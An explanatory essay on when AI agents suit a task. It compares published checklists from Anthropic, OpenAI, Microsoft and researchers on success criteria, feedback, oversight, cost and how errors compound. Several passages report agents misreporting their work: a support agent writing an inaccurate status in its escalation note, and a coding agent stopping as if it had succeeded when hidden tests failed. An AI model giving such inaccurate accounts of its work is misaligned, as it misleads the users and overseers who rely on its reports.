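# When AI agents suit a task: clear success criteria, feedback and human oversight

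## What an agent is and what the conditions say

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a step, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to choose the next step. *Building effective agents*, published by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic on December 19, 2024, draws on the company's work with dozens of teams building agents. According to its appendix, agents add the most value in tasks that require both conversation and action, have clear success criteria, allow feedback loops, and include meaningful human oversight. The appendix gives two examples, customer support and software development.

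Schluntz and Zhang separate agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance and the model fills in steps along it. For example, a shop could have a model sort its incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, then use ordinary code to send each group through its own prewritten process. In an agent, the model picks the next step itself. Usage varies considerably elsewhere. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* applies "workflow" to any sequence of steps toward a user's goal, including one that an agent carries out. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note about the post, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone shares their definition, and praised Schluntz and Zhang for stating theirs.

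Their first advice is to avoid agents where something simpler will do. For many applications, a single call to a model is enough, provided the developer supplies the relevant documents and a few examples. Agents are slower and cost more, and their errors can compound. They are worth these drawbacks on open-ended problems, where nobody can predict the number of steps or set out the sequence beforehand.

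### A bug fix

Anthropic describes a small code repair in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The instruction is to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. The tests are part of a test suite, a set of small programs that automatically check whether code behaves as specified. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the login code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, so the model writes a one-line report and the loop ends after four turns.

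The second test run completes a feedback loop, in which an agent acts, sees the result, and corrects itself. If a test had still failed, the agent would have used the error message to make another edit. Schluntz and Zhang call such results "ground truth" from the environment and consider them crucial at every step.

A loop can also stop early if the developer caps the number of turns or the spending. The developer can require permission before certain commands, and the agent can pause to ask the user a question. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic considers that fine for a narrow task but warns that an instruction like "improve this codebase" can keep an agent running for a long time.

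In a typical run that Anthropic published from its coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model wrote a script to reproduce the reported bug, changed the source code, re-ran the script to check the fix, and submitted its work after 12 steps. Some other tasks took more than 100 turns. Each submission was then graded by tests that the agent could not see, and the agent often stopped as if it had succeeded when its work failed them. In some of these cases, it had patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. An agent can therefore work through each step properly and still submit inadequate work if its own checks cover less than what people want from the result.

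In a team, the agent or its user submits the repaired code as a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project, review the proposal before they merge it. Before the merge, a bad fix does little more than take up the reviewers' time.

### A refund

Handling a refund follows the same loop, but the agent also deals with a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of an imaginary shop and uses a language model to play its customers. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent must first identify her by email address, or by name and postcode. It then looks up the order and confirms that the shop has delivered it. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered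 order, so the agent should explain that she cannot have both, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She prefers whichever saves more, so the agent lists the details of the return, including the card to be refunded, waits for an explicit yes, and calls the function that changes the shop's records.

A support case counts as a resolution if it ends with the problem solved, though companies define resolutions differently. If a request goes beyond what the agent can do, the shop's rules require it to transfer the customer to a person, which is called an escalation. The equivalent for a coding agent, as OpenAI notes, is to hand control back to the user.

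Yao and colleagues also published a run that went wrong. A customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged the keyboard first, which left a $3.17 difference to refund, and then tried to exchange the thermostat. The shop's software returned an error because the first exchange had changed the order's status. The agent escalated the case and incorrectly wrote in its note that the status was still "delivered".

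In this case, the support agent got feedback only after it had used up the one exchange that the rules allowed, so it could not try again. The term "feedback loop" also covers a coding agent running tests, but that loop is better because the agent can re-run the tests as often as its budget permits, and a failed attempt normally does no harm.

### The four conditions

*Conversation and action* means that the agent both exchanges messages with a person and changes something through its tools. In the refund case, the agent learned from the conversation which option Mei Davis preferred, and it needed access to the shop's records to do more than recite the returns policy. Schluntz and Zhang do not explain why tasks that need both should suit agents especially well. A plausible reason is that people seldom put everything relevant into their first message, and a path that a programmer fixed in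 advance handles missing information badly.

A *success criterion* is a statement, made before the work starts, of what counts as a good result. For a bug fix, it can be that the failing tests now pass and no other test breaks. In a refund example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the ticket must have the status "resolved", the system must have processed the refund, and the agent must have verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than $100. Software can check all of these in a database or a log, without relying on the agent's own account. The example also requires empathy and a clear explanation, which are matters of judgement, so a second language model has to grade the conversation against written guidelines.

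If nobody states a success criterion, the model has to decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of its coding agent, suggests, for example, telling the agent to raise a web page's score on an automated quality test to 90 and to stop after five tries.

Success criteria and *feedback loops* are separate conditions, and a task can meet one without the other. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude*, a guide to support agents, proposes a customer satisfaction score of at least 4 out of 5, usually from a survey after the conversation. That criterion is clear, but the score arrives too late for the agent to correct anything in the conversation being rated. The company can use the scores to improve the agent for later customers, but that loop is slower and involves people.

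The fourth condition is *meaningful human oversight*, which means that someone examines the agent's plan, actions or results and can change or stop them. Schluntz and Zhang do not define "meaningful", but it presumably excludes a person who clicks "approve" without the time or knowledge to judge. In software, a reviewer can look at every change in a pull request before it takes effect. Customer support has no equivalent step. Customers can confirm that an action is what they want, but they may not know the company's rules. The company's staff may see only the cases that the agent escalates, so their oversight depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. Anthropic suggests measuring how reliably it does so, with a target of at least 95%.

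The need for human oversight is also in tension with the reason for using an agent, which is to have work done without a person at every step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that agents act with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what users intend.

Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, but in the same post they praise coding as a good field for agents because its problems are well-defined. These statements are consistent only if "well-defined" refers to the steps in the first and the goal in the second. A failing test defines the goal of a repair exactly, but nobody knows how many files to open or edits to try until the work is under way. On this reading, the four conditions identify which tasks with unpredictable steps are likely to justify the cost of an agent, not which tasks need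 one.

### The reasons for support and for coding

The post argues for each example separately. The table sorts its reasons by the condition that they bear on.

| Condition | Customer support | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and action | Support is a conversation that also needs outside information and actions; tools can fetch customer data, order history and help articles; software can issue refunds and update tickets | No reason about conversation |
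| Clear success criteria | Resolutions give a clear measure of success | Automated tests can verify solutions; problems are well-defined and structured; quality is objectively measurable |
| Feedback loops | No reason | Agents can use test results to improve a solution |
| Human oversight | No reason | People must still review code against wider system requirements |

Only clear success criteria have an entry in both columns. Schluntz and Zhang say both applications illustrate the four conditions, but they base the case for support on conversation and action, and the case for coding on tests and what agents can do with them. Support does have feedback and oversight, as the refund shows, but they don't use either in their argument for it. The rule seems to combine two rather different success stories.

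In customer support, the post adds, several companies charge their clients only for successful resolutions, which it takes as a sign of confidence in their agents. The pricing is some evidence of that confidence, since the companies' revenue depends on the outcome. How much it shows about whether customers' problems get solved depends on what the contract counts as a resolution.

The coding column's entry on human review is a caveat. Anthropic reported that its agent could by then solve 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real, human-checked tasks from open-source Python projects, working only from a written description. Schluntz and Zhang nevertheless call human review "crucial", because tests help to verify that code works but cannot ensure that it suits the larger system. A fix might pass every test but duplicate existing code or be hard for the maintainers to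 extend. Models' scores on the benchmark have since risen, from 40% to over 80% within one year according to Anthropic's later guide, but the caveat still applies because the benchmark also grades by running tests.

### What the post rests on

Schluntz and Zhang base the rule on Anthropic's experience working with customers and building its own agents. That is a respectable basis for engineering advice, and probably the best available in 2024. But they do not compare tasks that meet the conditions with tasks that lack them, or report how many projects met all four and still failed. Anthropic also sells the models that run such agents, so it will tend to hear more about projects that went well.

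Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, again relies on customers' stories. Some come from legal work, marketing and fraud detection, where no test suite can check whether the result is right. If those accounts are accurate, agents can be useful well outside the two original examples, though success stories cannot show how often similar projects failed. Fourteen months after the original post, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that "surprisingly little" was known about how people use agents.

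The rule can therefore be read in three ways. The conditions may be necessary, so agents should fail wherever one is missing, however good the model. They may be helpful but not necessary, so that an agent without them makes more mistakes or needs more supervision, and a stronger model can make up some of the difference. Or they may only describe where agents first succeeded. Software teams had test suites and code review long before they had agents, and support departments had ticket systems and written policies, so both were easy places to start. Deciding between these readings requires evidence of how agents perform when a condition is absent or weak, and of whether that changes as models improve.

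## What builders of agents advise and what they do

Several companies and researchers have published checklists for deciding whether a task needs an agent. Barry Zhang, who co-wrote the December 2024 post, presented one in his conference talk *How We Build Effective Agents* (Zhang, 2025). He told developers to consider how complex and valuable the task is, whether the model has the critical capabilities, and how serious errors would be and how easy they would be to discover.

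A task is complex enough for an agent if nobody can map the full decision tree in advance. If someone can, Zhang recommends a workflow, because developers can then improve each step separately and control its cost. Value matters because an agent uses tokens as it explores, and providers charge for these small pieces of text. The critical capabilities are the skills the whole job depends on. For a coding agent, they include writing useful code, debugging it and recovering from errors. A weakness in one of them can multiply the cost and delay but need not end the project, so Zhang suggests narrowing the task and trying again.

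The last item on the list is mostly a warning about serious errors that nobody notices. Developers can limit the damage by giving the agent read-only access or having people check more of its work. But Zhang points out that both measures also reduce the autonomy that makes an agent worth having.

The 2024 post lists human oversight among the features of suitable tasks, while the talk treats it as a remedy with a drawback. Zhang's later version seems more useful, both to experts and to companies adopting agents because others have, since a company can add a reviewer to almost any task if it is willing to pay for one. Tasks differ much more in how easily errors can be found. Errors are easier to find in coding because automated tests expose many of them.

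OpenAI's practical guide recommends agents for three kinds of work that have resisted ordinary automation: decisions that need judgement, such as approving refunds; tasks whose rules have become too intricate to maintain, such as security reviews of suppliers; and work that relies on unstructured data, such as processing a home insurance claim. None of these criteria concerns whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. The guide discusses errors only later, in its advice on safeguards. It advises developers to rate the risk of each tool by whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It also recommends that the agent hand over to a person after too many failed attempts or before a high-risk action.

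OpenAI gives refund approval as its example of a good task for an agent, but it also lists large refunds among its examples of high-risk actions. The two are compatible if the agent handles small refunds alone and a person approves large ones. Two requests that call for the same reasoning can then need different supervision because the amounts differ.

Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* is a guide for office workers who use the company's AI assistant. Its four criteria are repeatability, impact, error detectability and time sensitivity. A weekly status report is a strong candidate for automation because it follows the same pattern each time and its reader can check the numbers against the source. Microsoft is more wary of spreadsheets, where a wrong formula can go unnoticed. Urgency favours automation, unless it leaves no time to review the result.

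Microsoft appears to contradict everyone else on repeatability. Zhang and OpenAI would use conventional software or a workflow for a predictable task, whereas Microsoft leaves exploratory work to people. They probably have different alternatives in mind. Microsoft is helping an employee decide whether to delegate a job or do it personally, and a routine job is safer to delegate. Zhang is helping a developer choose between two ways of automating a job. A task can also be both repetitive and unpredictable. A software team fixes bugs every week, but each bug can require a different series of steps.

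### A hospital discharge agent and a code reviewer

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, turned this kind of advice into a form that a team completes before it chooses a design. They call it the Agency Justification Record. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

1. **Open-ended structure.** Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps in advance.
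2. **Unstructured context.** Success depends on interpreting ordinary language or ambiguous information.
3. **Cross-system actions.** The agent has to inspect or change other systems, not just produce text.
4. **Evaluable progress.** Explicit success criteria or intermediate checks reveal a bad course before it does harm.
5. **Bounded risk.** The team can limit the harm, for example through reversible actions or approval steps.
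6. **Advantage over baselines.** The team commits in advance to a measurable improvement that would justify the extra complexity.

However many criteria a task meets, it does not suit an agent if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, if nobody can verify the outcome, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Arora and colleagues also reject designs that use several agents only because dividing the work among them looks neat.

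In their first example, Arora and colleagues approve a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating agent divides the work among three others. One compares the patient's medication records, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and the third drafts instructions for the patient. The order of steps varies, the information includes clinical notes and insurers' letters, and the work spans several computer systems, so the task meets the first three criteria. Staff can see whether the medication records agree and whether a clinician has signed off, which satisfies the fourth. The risk is bounded because nothing becomes final without that sign-off. For the sixth criterion, the team must aim to reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients.

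Committing to a number in advance is sensible because it stops a team from inventing a justification afterwards. But 90 patients may be too few to detect a 20% reduction in medication errors. If one discharge in ten contained an error, 90 discharges would contain about nine errors, and a 20% reduction would leave about seven. A difference of two could easily arise by chance.

The approval also seems to break the rule against high-stakes actions, because a mistake could directly harm a patient. Arora and colleagues address this in a second document that sets out what an approved agent may do. The discharge agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician. It may never sign discharge orders, change standing medication orders or send instructions to the patient. It must stop if data missing from the chart remain unresolved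 for two hours. The rule therefore has to apply to the agent's own actions, not to the whole task. A team can make a dangerous task eligible by leaving the dangerous steps to people, but patients then depend on how carefully clinicians read the drafts.

The second example comes from software, supposedly the field that suits agents best. A proposed agent would read pull requests, apply a team's style rules and draft comments for developers. The task meets the fourth and fifth criteria, because the agent's accuracy is easy to evaluate and a developer checks each comment before it appears. It fails the other four because the steps are mostly known, the rules are explicit, the agent only reads code, and the expected gain over the existing process is small. Arora and colleagues reject the agent in favour of a simpler pipeline that sends the code to a model with a prepared prompt.

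The code reviewer has clear success criteria and human oversight, and developers give it feedback whenever they accept or dismiss a comment. It comes close to meeting the conditions in the 2024 post, but it doesn't need to be an agent. That depends largely on how narrowly the team defines the job. A reviewer that had to trace a suspected bug through dozens of files could not follow a fixed sequence of steps, and might well warrant an agent.

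Two senior practitioners, one from business software and one from healthcare, advised Arora and colleagues on the criteria. Nobody has yet tested the record on real projects. The examples show how to fill it in, but not whether teams that use it make better decisions.

| List | Predictability of the steps | Telling good results from bad | Consequences of errors | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
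| Anthropic, 2024 | Agents for open-ended problems | Clear success criteria and feedback loops | Not among the four conditions | Meaningful oversight is a condition |
| Zhang | Agents for ambiguous tasks | Errors should be easy to discover | Errors should not be too costly | Extra oversight reduces risk but limits scale |
| OpenAI | Agents where fixed rules fall short | Not among the three criteria | Risk ratings for each tool | People take over after repeated failures or before risky actions |
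| Microsoft | Prefers repeatable tasks | Errors should be easy to spot and correct | Low impact makes delegation easier | People review results before use |
| Arora and colleagues | Agents for open-ended tasks | Progress must be evaluable | Risk must be bounded; irreversible actions disqualify | Approval and takeover help to bound the risk |

The later lists give much more weight to the consequences of a mistake. The 2024 post warns about compounding errors and recommends testing in sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can do no outside damage. But none of its four conditions covers the consequences of errors. Reversibility is probably the most important addition, since a wrong refund may be hard to recover, while a bad code edit is easy to discard. Gartner's *The AI Agent Reality Check* (2026) finds agents currently valuable where the work is dynamic and errors have little effect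 on the business. Anthropic's later guide similarly advises against relying on a single agent when the first answer must be perfect every time.

Like Anthropic, most of the other advisers have something to sell. OpenAI and Microsoft sell models or agents, and Gartner sells research. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* opens with a survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies already used agents, but that figure doesn't show that the agents work well. The advice to start with something simpler deserves more trust. Agents tend to use more tokens than simpler systems, so a company that sells tokens has little reason to give this advice unless it believes the advice helps its customers.

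### A clear goal and an open path

Like the 2024 post, the lists of Zhang and of Arora and colleagues call for a clear goal and a path that is not fixed in advance. OpenAI's guide for business leaders illustrates this with three ways to respond to three failed logins to an account. In a fixed workflow, the software checks whether the account has been active in the past 24 hours. If it has not, the software locks the account and sends a password reset email. In the second design, a model performs one step of the workflow. It judges the risk by comparing the current location with the last five, and the software follows the branch for low or high risk. In the third design, an agent has the goal of protecting the account. It analyses the data, makes a plan, chooses its tools and checks its findings before it decides. It can also change the plan, ask for clarification or write an incident report.

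"Protect the account" is still a poor success criterion, because an agent could meet it by locking every account, including those whose owners had just mistyped their passwords. A better version might be to keep intruders out and let the real owner back in within ten minutes. The wording matters more for the agent than for the workflow, where a programmer has already decided when to lock an account. The agent makes that decision itself and has to guess whatever the company left out of the goal.

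Teams often have to work out their criteria as they go. Anthropic recommends writing tests for an agent early, because this forces the team to specify what success means. The makers of Descript, a video editor, decided that their agent should avoid breaking things, do what the user asked and do it well. People graded its work at first. The team later switched to language models that used criteria from the product team, and people still check the grading from time to time. The company could apparently measure quality regularly this way, even though "do it well" is far less exact than a passing test.

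Clear criteria and feedback also help systems that are not agents. In a pattern that Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, one model call produces a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. Suggested uses include literary translation. This is a workflow because the programmer has fixed the cycle, but it still needs clear evaluation criteria and depends entirely on feedback. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* adds that the extra rounds multiply token use, and recommends them only where developers can measure the improvement.

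### What ten cents buys

Zhang gave high-volume customer support as an example of a task that may not justify an agent, although support is one of the two model applications in the 2024 post. A company might budget about ten cents per case, which Zhang said would buy 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. He suggested using a workflow for the most common scenarios, which would capture most of the value.

The two positions are closer than they look, because a company can send routine questions through a workflow and keep an agent for unusual cases. But support is then a much weaker example of a task for agents, since the agent would handle only those unusual cases. The argument also then depends on prices, which have changed since the talk.

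At Claude Sonnet 4's 2025 price of $3 per million input tokens, ten cents bought about 33,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2, so ten cents buys 50,000. But newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to an earlier version of *Pricing*, so ten cents buys only about 15% more text on Sonnet 5.5 than it did on Sonnet 4.

An agent also rereads the conversation at every step. Suppose it starts with 6,000 tokens of rules and tool descriptions and calls the model ten times. Each round adds 500 tokens to the conversation, including 200 tokens of model output. The last call reads 10,500 tokens, but the ten calls together read 82,500. Caching reduces the bill, because the provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. The table applies current prices to this example.

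| Model | Input tokens for ten cents | Cost of the case without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.9 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50,000 | 18.5 cents | 5.3 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25,000 | 37 cents | 10.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12,500 | 74 cents | 19.9 cents |

With caching, a mid-range model can handle the case for about half of Zhang's budget, though the strongest model still exceeds it. The smallest model costs almost nothing, but Anthropic recommends it for work such as classification and routing, which are typical steps in a workflow. The cached prices assume the customer answers within five minutes, after which the cheaper form of storage expires. Longer storage costs more, but the Sonnet case would still cost about seven cents.

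Token prices are therefore a weaker objection to support agents than they may have been in early 2025, but human labour may be a stronger one. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that tokens often make up only 20% to 25% of the variable cost of a bank's customer service agent, while human oversight makes up 70% to 75%. In a separate example, an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer. McKinsey expects risk experts and other specialists to review 10% to 20% of onboarding runs.

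Those are a consultancy's estimates for banks, and an online shop may need much less review, but they support Zhang's point that oversight has a cost. The company saves most by having people examine fewer cases, which is safe only if it has another way to find mistakes.

### What teams run in production

The best study of what builders do is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilot use. They also received 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 from people whose systems were in production or pilot use.

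Most of these systems had little freedom. In the survey, 68% took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 followed a structured workflow. One of these, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model works independently within each stage but cannot change the order of the stages. Under the 2024 post's definitions, this is a workflow that contains agents, or perhaps just a workflow. Only one system could explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automatic checks.

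The teams also followed much of the advice about limiting damage. One company's agent for investigating technical incidents writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Other agents can make changes, but only after their work passes rule-based checks in a sandbox. About half of the surveyed systems serve their own company's employees, and several teams told Pan and colleagues that they started there because errors do less harm and experts are available.

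Some jobs leave more time for human review than others. Fifteen of the 20 systems can work in the background, some of them overnight, so a person can inspect their reports before anyone acts on them. The other five must respond in real time. Two of these hold spoken conversations, which move too fast for a person to approve every sentence.

People also do much of the evaluation. In the survey, 74% of respondents said they relied on human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Some teams sent answers with low confidence scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Only 31 people answered the question, and even in a random sample of that size, the 74% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The figure covers both experts who test an agent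 during development and those who approve its actions in use, so it does not mean that a person checks three-quarters of agents at work.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct results) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. The other five had built their own benchmarks, and some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data.

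Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which fast automatic checks exist. The insurance agent gets its feedback from financial losses or from delays in approving a patient's treatment, far too late to correct the original case. Yet it is in use, as are agents in 26 fields, including finance and corporate services, so fast automatic feedback cannot be necessary for deployment. Teams seem to make up for its absence with fixed steps and human experts, as one would expect if the conditions are helpful but replaceable.

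It is harder to say whether the substitutes work well, because the study includes only systems that had reached at least pilot use. Abandoned projects may have had just as many fixed steps and reviewers. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks or from events and courses about agents, and companies could decline to take part. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

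Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative that did not use one, such as existing software or human work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent. This result is encouraging but may be inflated, because people whose agents lost the comparison would have been less likely to deploy them. The most common measure of success was time to finish the work, which can improve while quality gets worse. Few teams appear to meet Arora and colleagues' sixth criterion, a measurable advantage defined before the agent is built.

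The survey is also ageing. Many of the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and Anthropic has since retired the two Claude models from its own service. Better models might let teams allow agents more steps, but one interviewed team kept old models running because newer ones broke systems it had tuned to the old ones' behaviour.

More recent work has tried to assess agents without asking their builders. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, rated 30 publicly available agents from their code and documentation, on a scale from zero to seven. Seventeen scored one and one scored two. For the other 12, the language models that judged the evidence had not seen enough files to decide. The low scores partly reflect the rules, which cap scores at two without evidence from actual runs. That cap is reasonable because, even if a developer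 has documented and coded an approval step, only a run shows whether the agent stops and waits.

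## Why checks and feedback should matter: the theory

Most of the builders' checklists include whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a general reason for this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which is that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku means trying many numbers against the rules, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but a layperson can see within minutes whether it works.

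People can often make checking easier by preparing for it. Marking a maths competition is trivial with an answer key. Checking a program by reading it line by line is tedious, but running it against a thorough set of tests takes seconds. Preparation has limits, though. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone mark answers to "Name a Dutch footballer", but a correct answer might not be on the list.

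### Verifier's law

According to what Wei calls verifier's law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score best. This requires a way to score the attempts, and Wei lists five properties that make scoring work well. The table applies them to a bug fix and a refund.

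| Property | Bug fix with a test suite | Refund conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Largely, since the failing test must pass | For the amount and the recipient, less so for tone |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Often | For the shop's records; a customer's rating comes later |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | For records; people read conversations slowly |
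| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Depends on what the tests cover | Ratings may reflect the shop's policy as much as the agent's work |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Roughly, by the share of tests passed | Roughly, by rating |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, relies on tasks like these. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

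The evidence for this is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but they show much less about how it does on others.

### Easy to train and safe to delegate

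Verifier's law is about training models, while the conditions in Anthropic's 2024 post are about using them. A task may be easy to train models on because developers can check the results, but it is safer to delegate only if the user can check them too. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a post on a personal blog, illustrates the difference with competition maths. Developers can train a model on old problems because they have the answers. But when a new problem has no answer key, checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it, so the user of even an excellent model cannot tell which answers are wrong.

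Conversely, people can judge some results that developers have no program to score. A couple, for example, can judge a seating plan for their own wedding at a glance.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how trainable each US occupation is. They used the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash to assess 17,951 tasks from a standard database of occupations. Tasks that require a human body scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, two of which, verification and feedback, closely match conditions in the 2024 post. A task scores 10 for verification if a program can determine whether the result is right, and 1 if only rare experts can judge it and they disagree. It scores 10 for feedback if signals are continuous and specific at every step, and 1 if they are rare, delayed and general. The averages were 5.2 for verification and 5.9 for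 feedback.

These two scores tend to rise and fall together. A single factor explains 69% of the variation among the eight dimensions, and feedback and verification have the largest weights in it. Tasks with clear criteria but no timely feedback may therefore be fairly unusual.

On the overall index, which runs from 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations come first with an average of 56.1. Office and administrative support, the group that includes customer service representatives, comes second with 53.2. Customer service is probably less trainable than the small gap with software suggests, because the office average also includes data entry keyers at 76 and order clerks at 74, whose work is easier to check than a conversation with an unhappy customer.

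Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators also score above the median on the index. Their instruments show results immediately, and software can simulate much of the work. Yet few people would conclude that an agent should run a reactor unsupervised. An agent's training depends on how well developers can score its practice attempts, but whether people can safely delegate work to it depends on who would notice a real mistake and how much harm the mistake would do.

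### How errors compound

Checks become more important as a job gets longer. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 98% of the time, and fails if any step is wrong. If an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the agent's chance of success is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

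If a check after each step catches 90% of errors and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99.76% of the time. The first attempt is right in 98% of cases. In another 1.76%, it is wrong, the check catches the error, and the retry is right (0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98). All 20 steps then succeed about 95% of the time.

| Errors the check catches | Retries | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|
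| None | None | 98% | 67% |
| 90% | One | 99.76% | 95% |
| 90% | Unlimited | 99.80% | 96% |
| 99% | One | 99.94% | 99% |

Further retries barely help, because most of the remaining errors are ones that the check missed. A better check helps much more.

The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects good work, that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, and that the first attempt did no lasting damage. The last assumption was false in the botched keyboard exchange.

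Retries can help weaker models a great deal when these assumptions hold. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models attempt each task five times in simulated web services. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models. A reliable way to pick out a successful attempt would therefore remove most of the difference between strong and weak models. However, Wan and colleagues point out that an agent that changes real records cannot retry without consequences.

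Feedback can be valuable even when an agent doesn't catch an error immediately. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In an example with invented figures, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 60% do.

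The agent also has to use the feedback. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often feedback prevented a failure.

### When errors are correlated

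Real errors are seldom independent. If each of the 20 steps still has a 2% error rate overall, the chance of getting them all right can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no run contains more than one error, and 98% if the errors always fall together in the same 2% of runs. Clustering raises the success rate because a second error in the same run doesn't add another failed run.

Wan and colleagues found a large effect in this direction. If subtasks succeeded or failed independently, the models' results on single subtasks would imply 41% success on chains of 20. The actual rate was 74%, excluding chains that none of the models could pass. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls to the simulated services, so a chain of 20 subtasks did not require 20 separate successes. Wan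 and colleagues also think that a model able to handle the early parts of a simulated service tends to handle the later parts.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-hour one. Ord withdrew the claim of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis showed that the failure rate declines over the course of a task for every model Hamilton examined.

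With the typical decline in failure rate that Hamilton estimated, the same agent would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But it would succeed on only 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%. The failure rate may decline because some tasks are easier than others of the same length, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Agents that get far into a long task would then mostly be working on the easier ones.

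One error can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed, although harder tasks may explain some of the difference. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a simulated vending machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but each had some runs where it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. An average error rate per step poorly describes an agent that usually does well but occasionally fails completely.

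The more worrying correlation is between an agent's errors and those of the model checking it. If an agent misreads a refund policy, a second copy of the same model may well misread it too and approve the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they come from the same developer and when they are more accurate. On one leaderboard, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In its own experiments, the problems reported by two reviews overlapped by 52% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did. A different model is therefore a somewhat more independent check than a second copy of the same one, but not a fully independent one.

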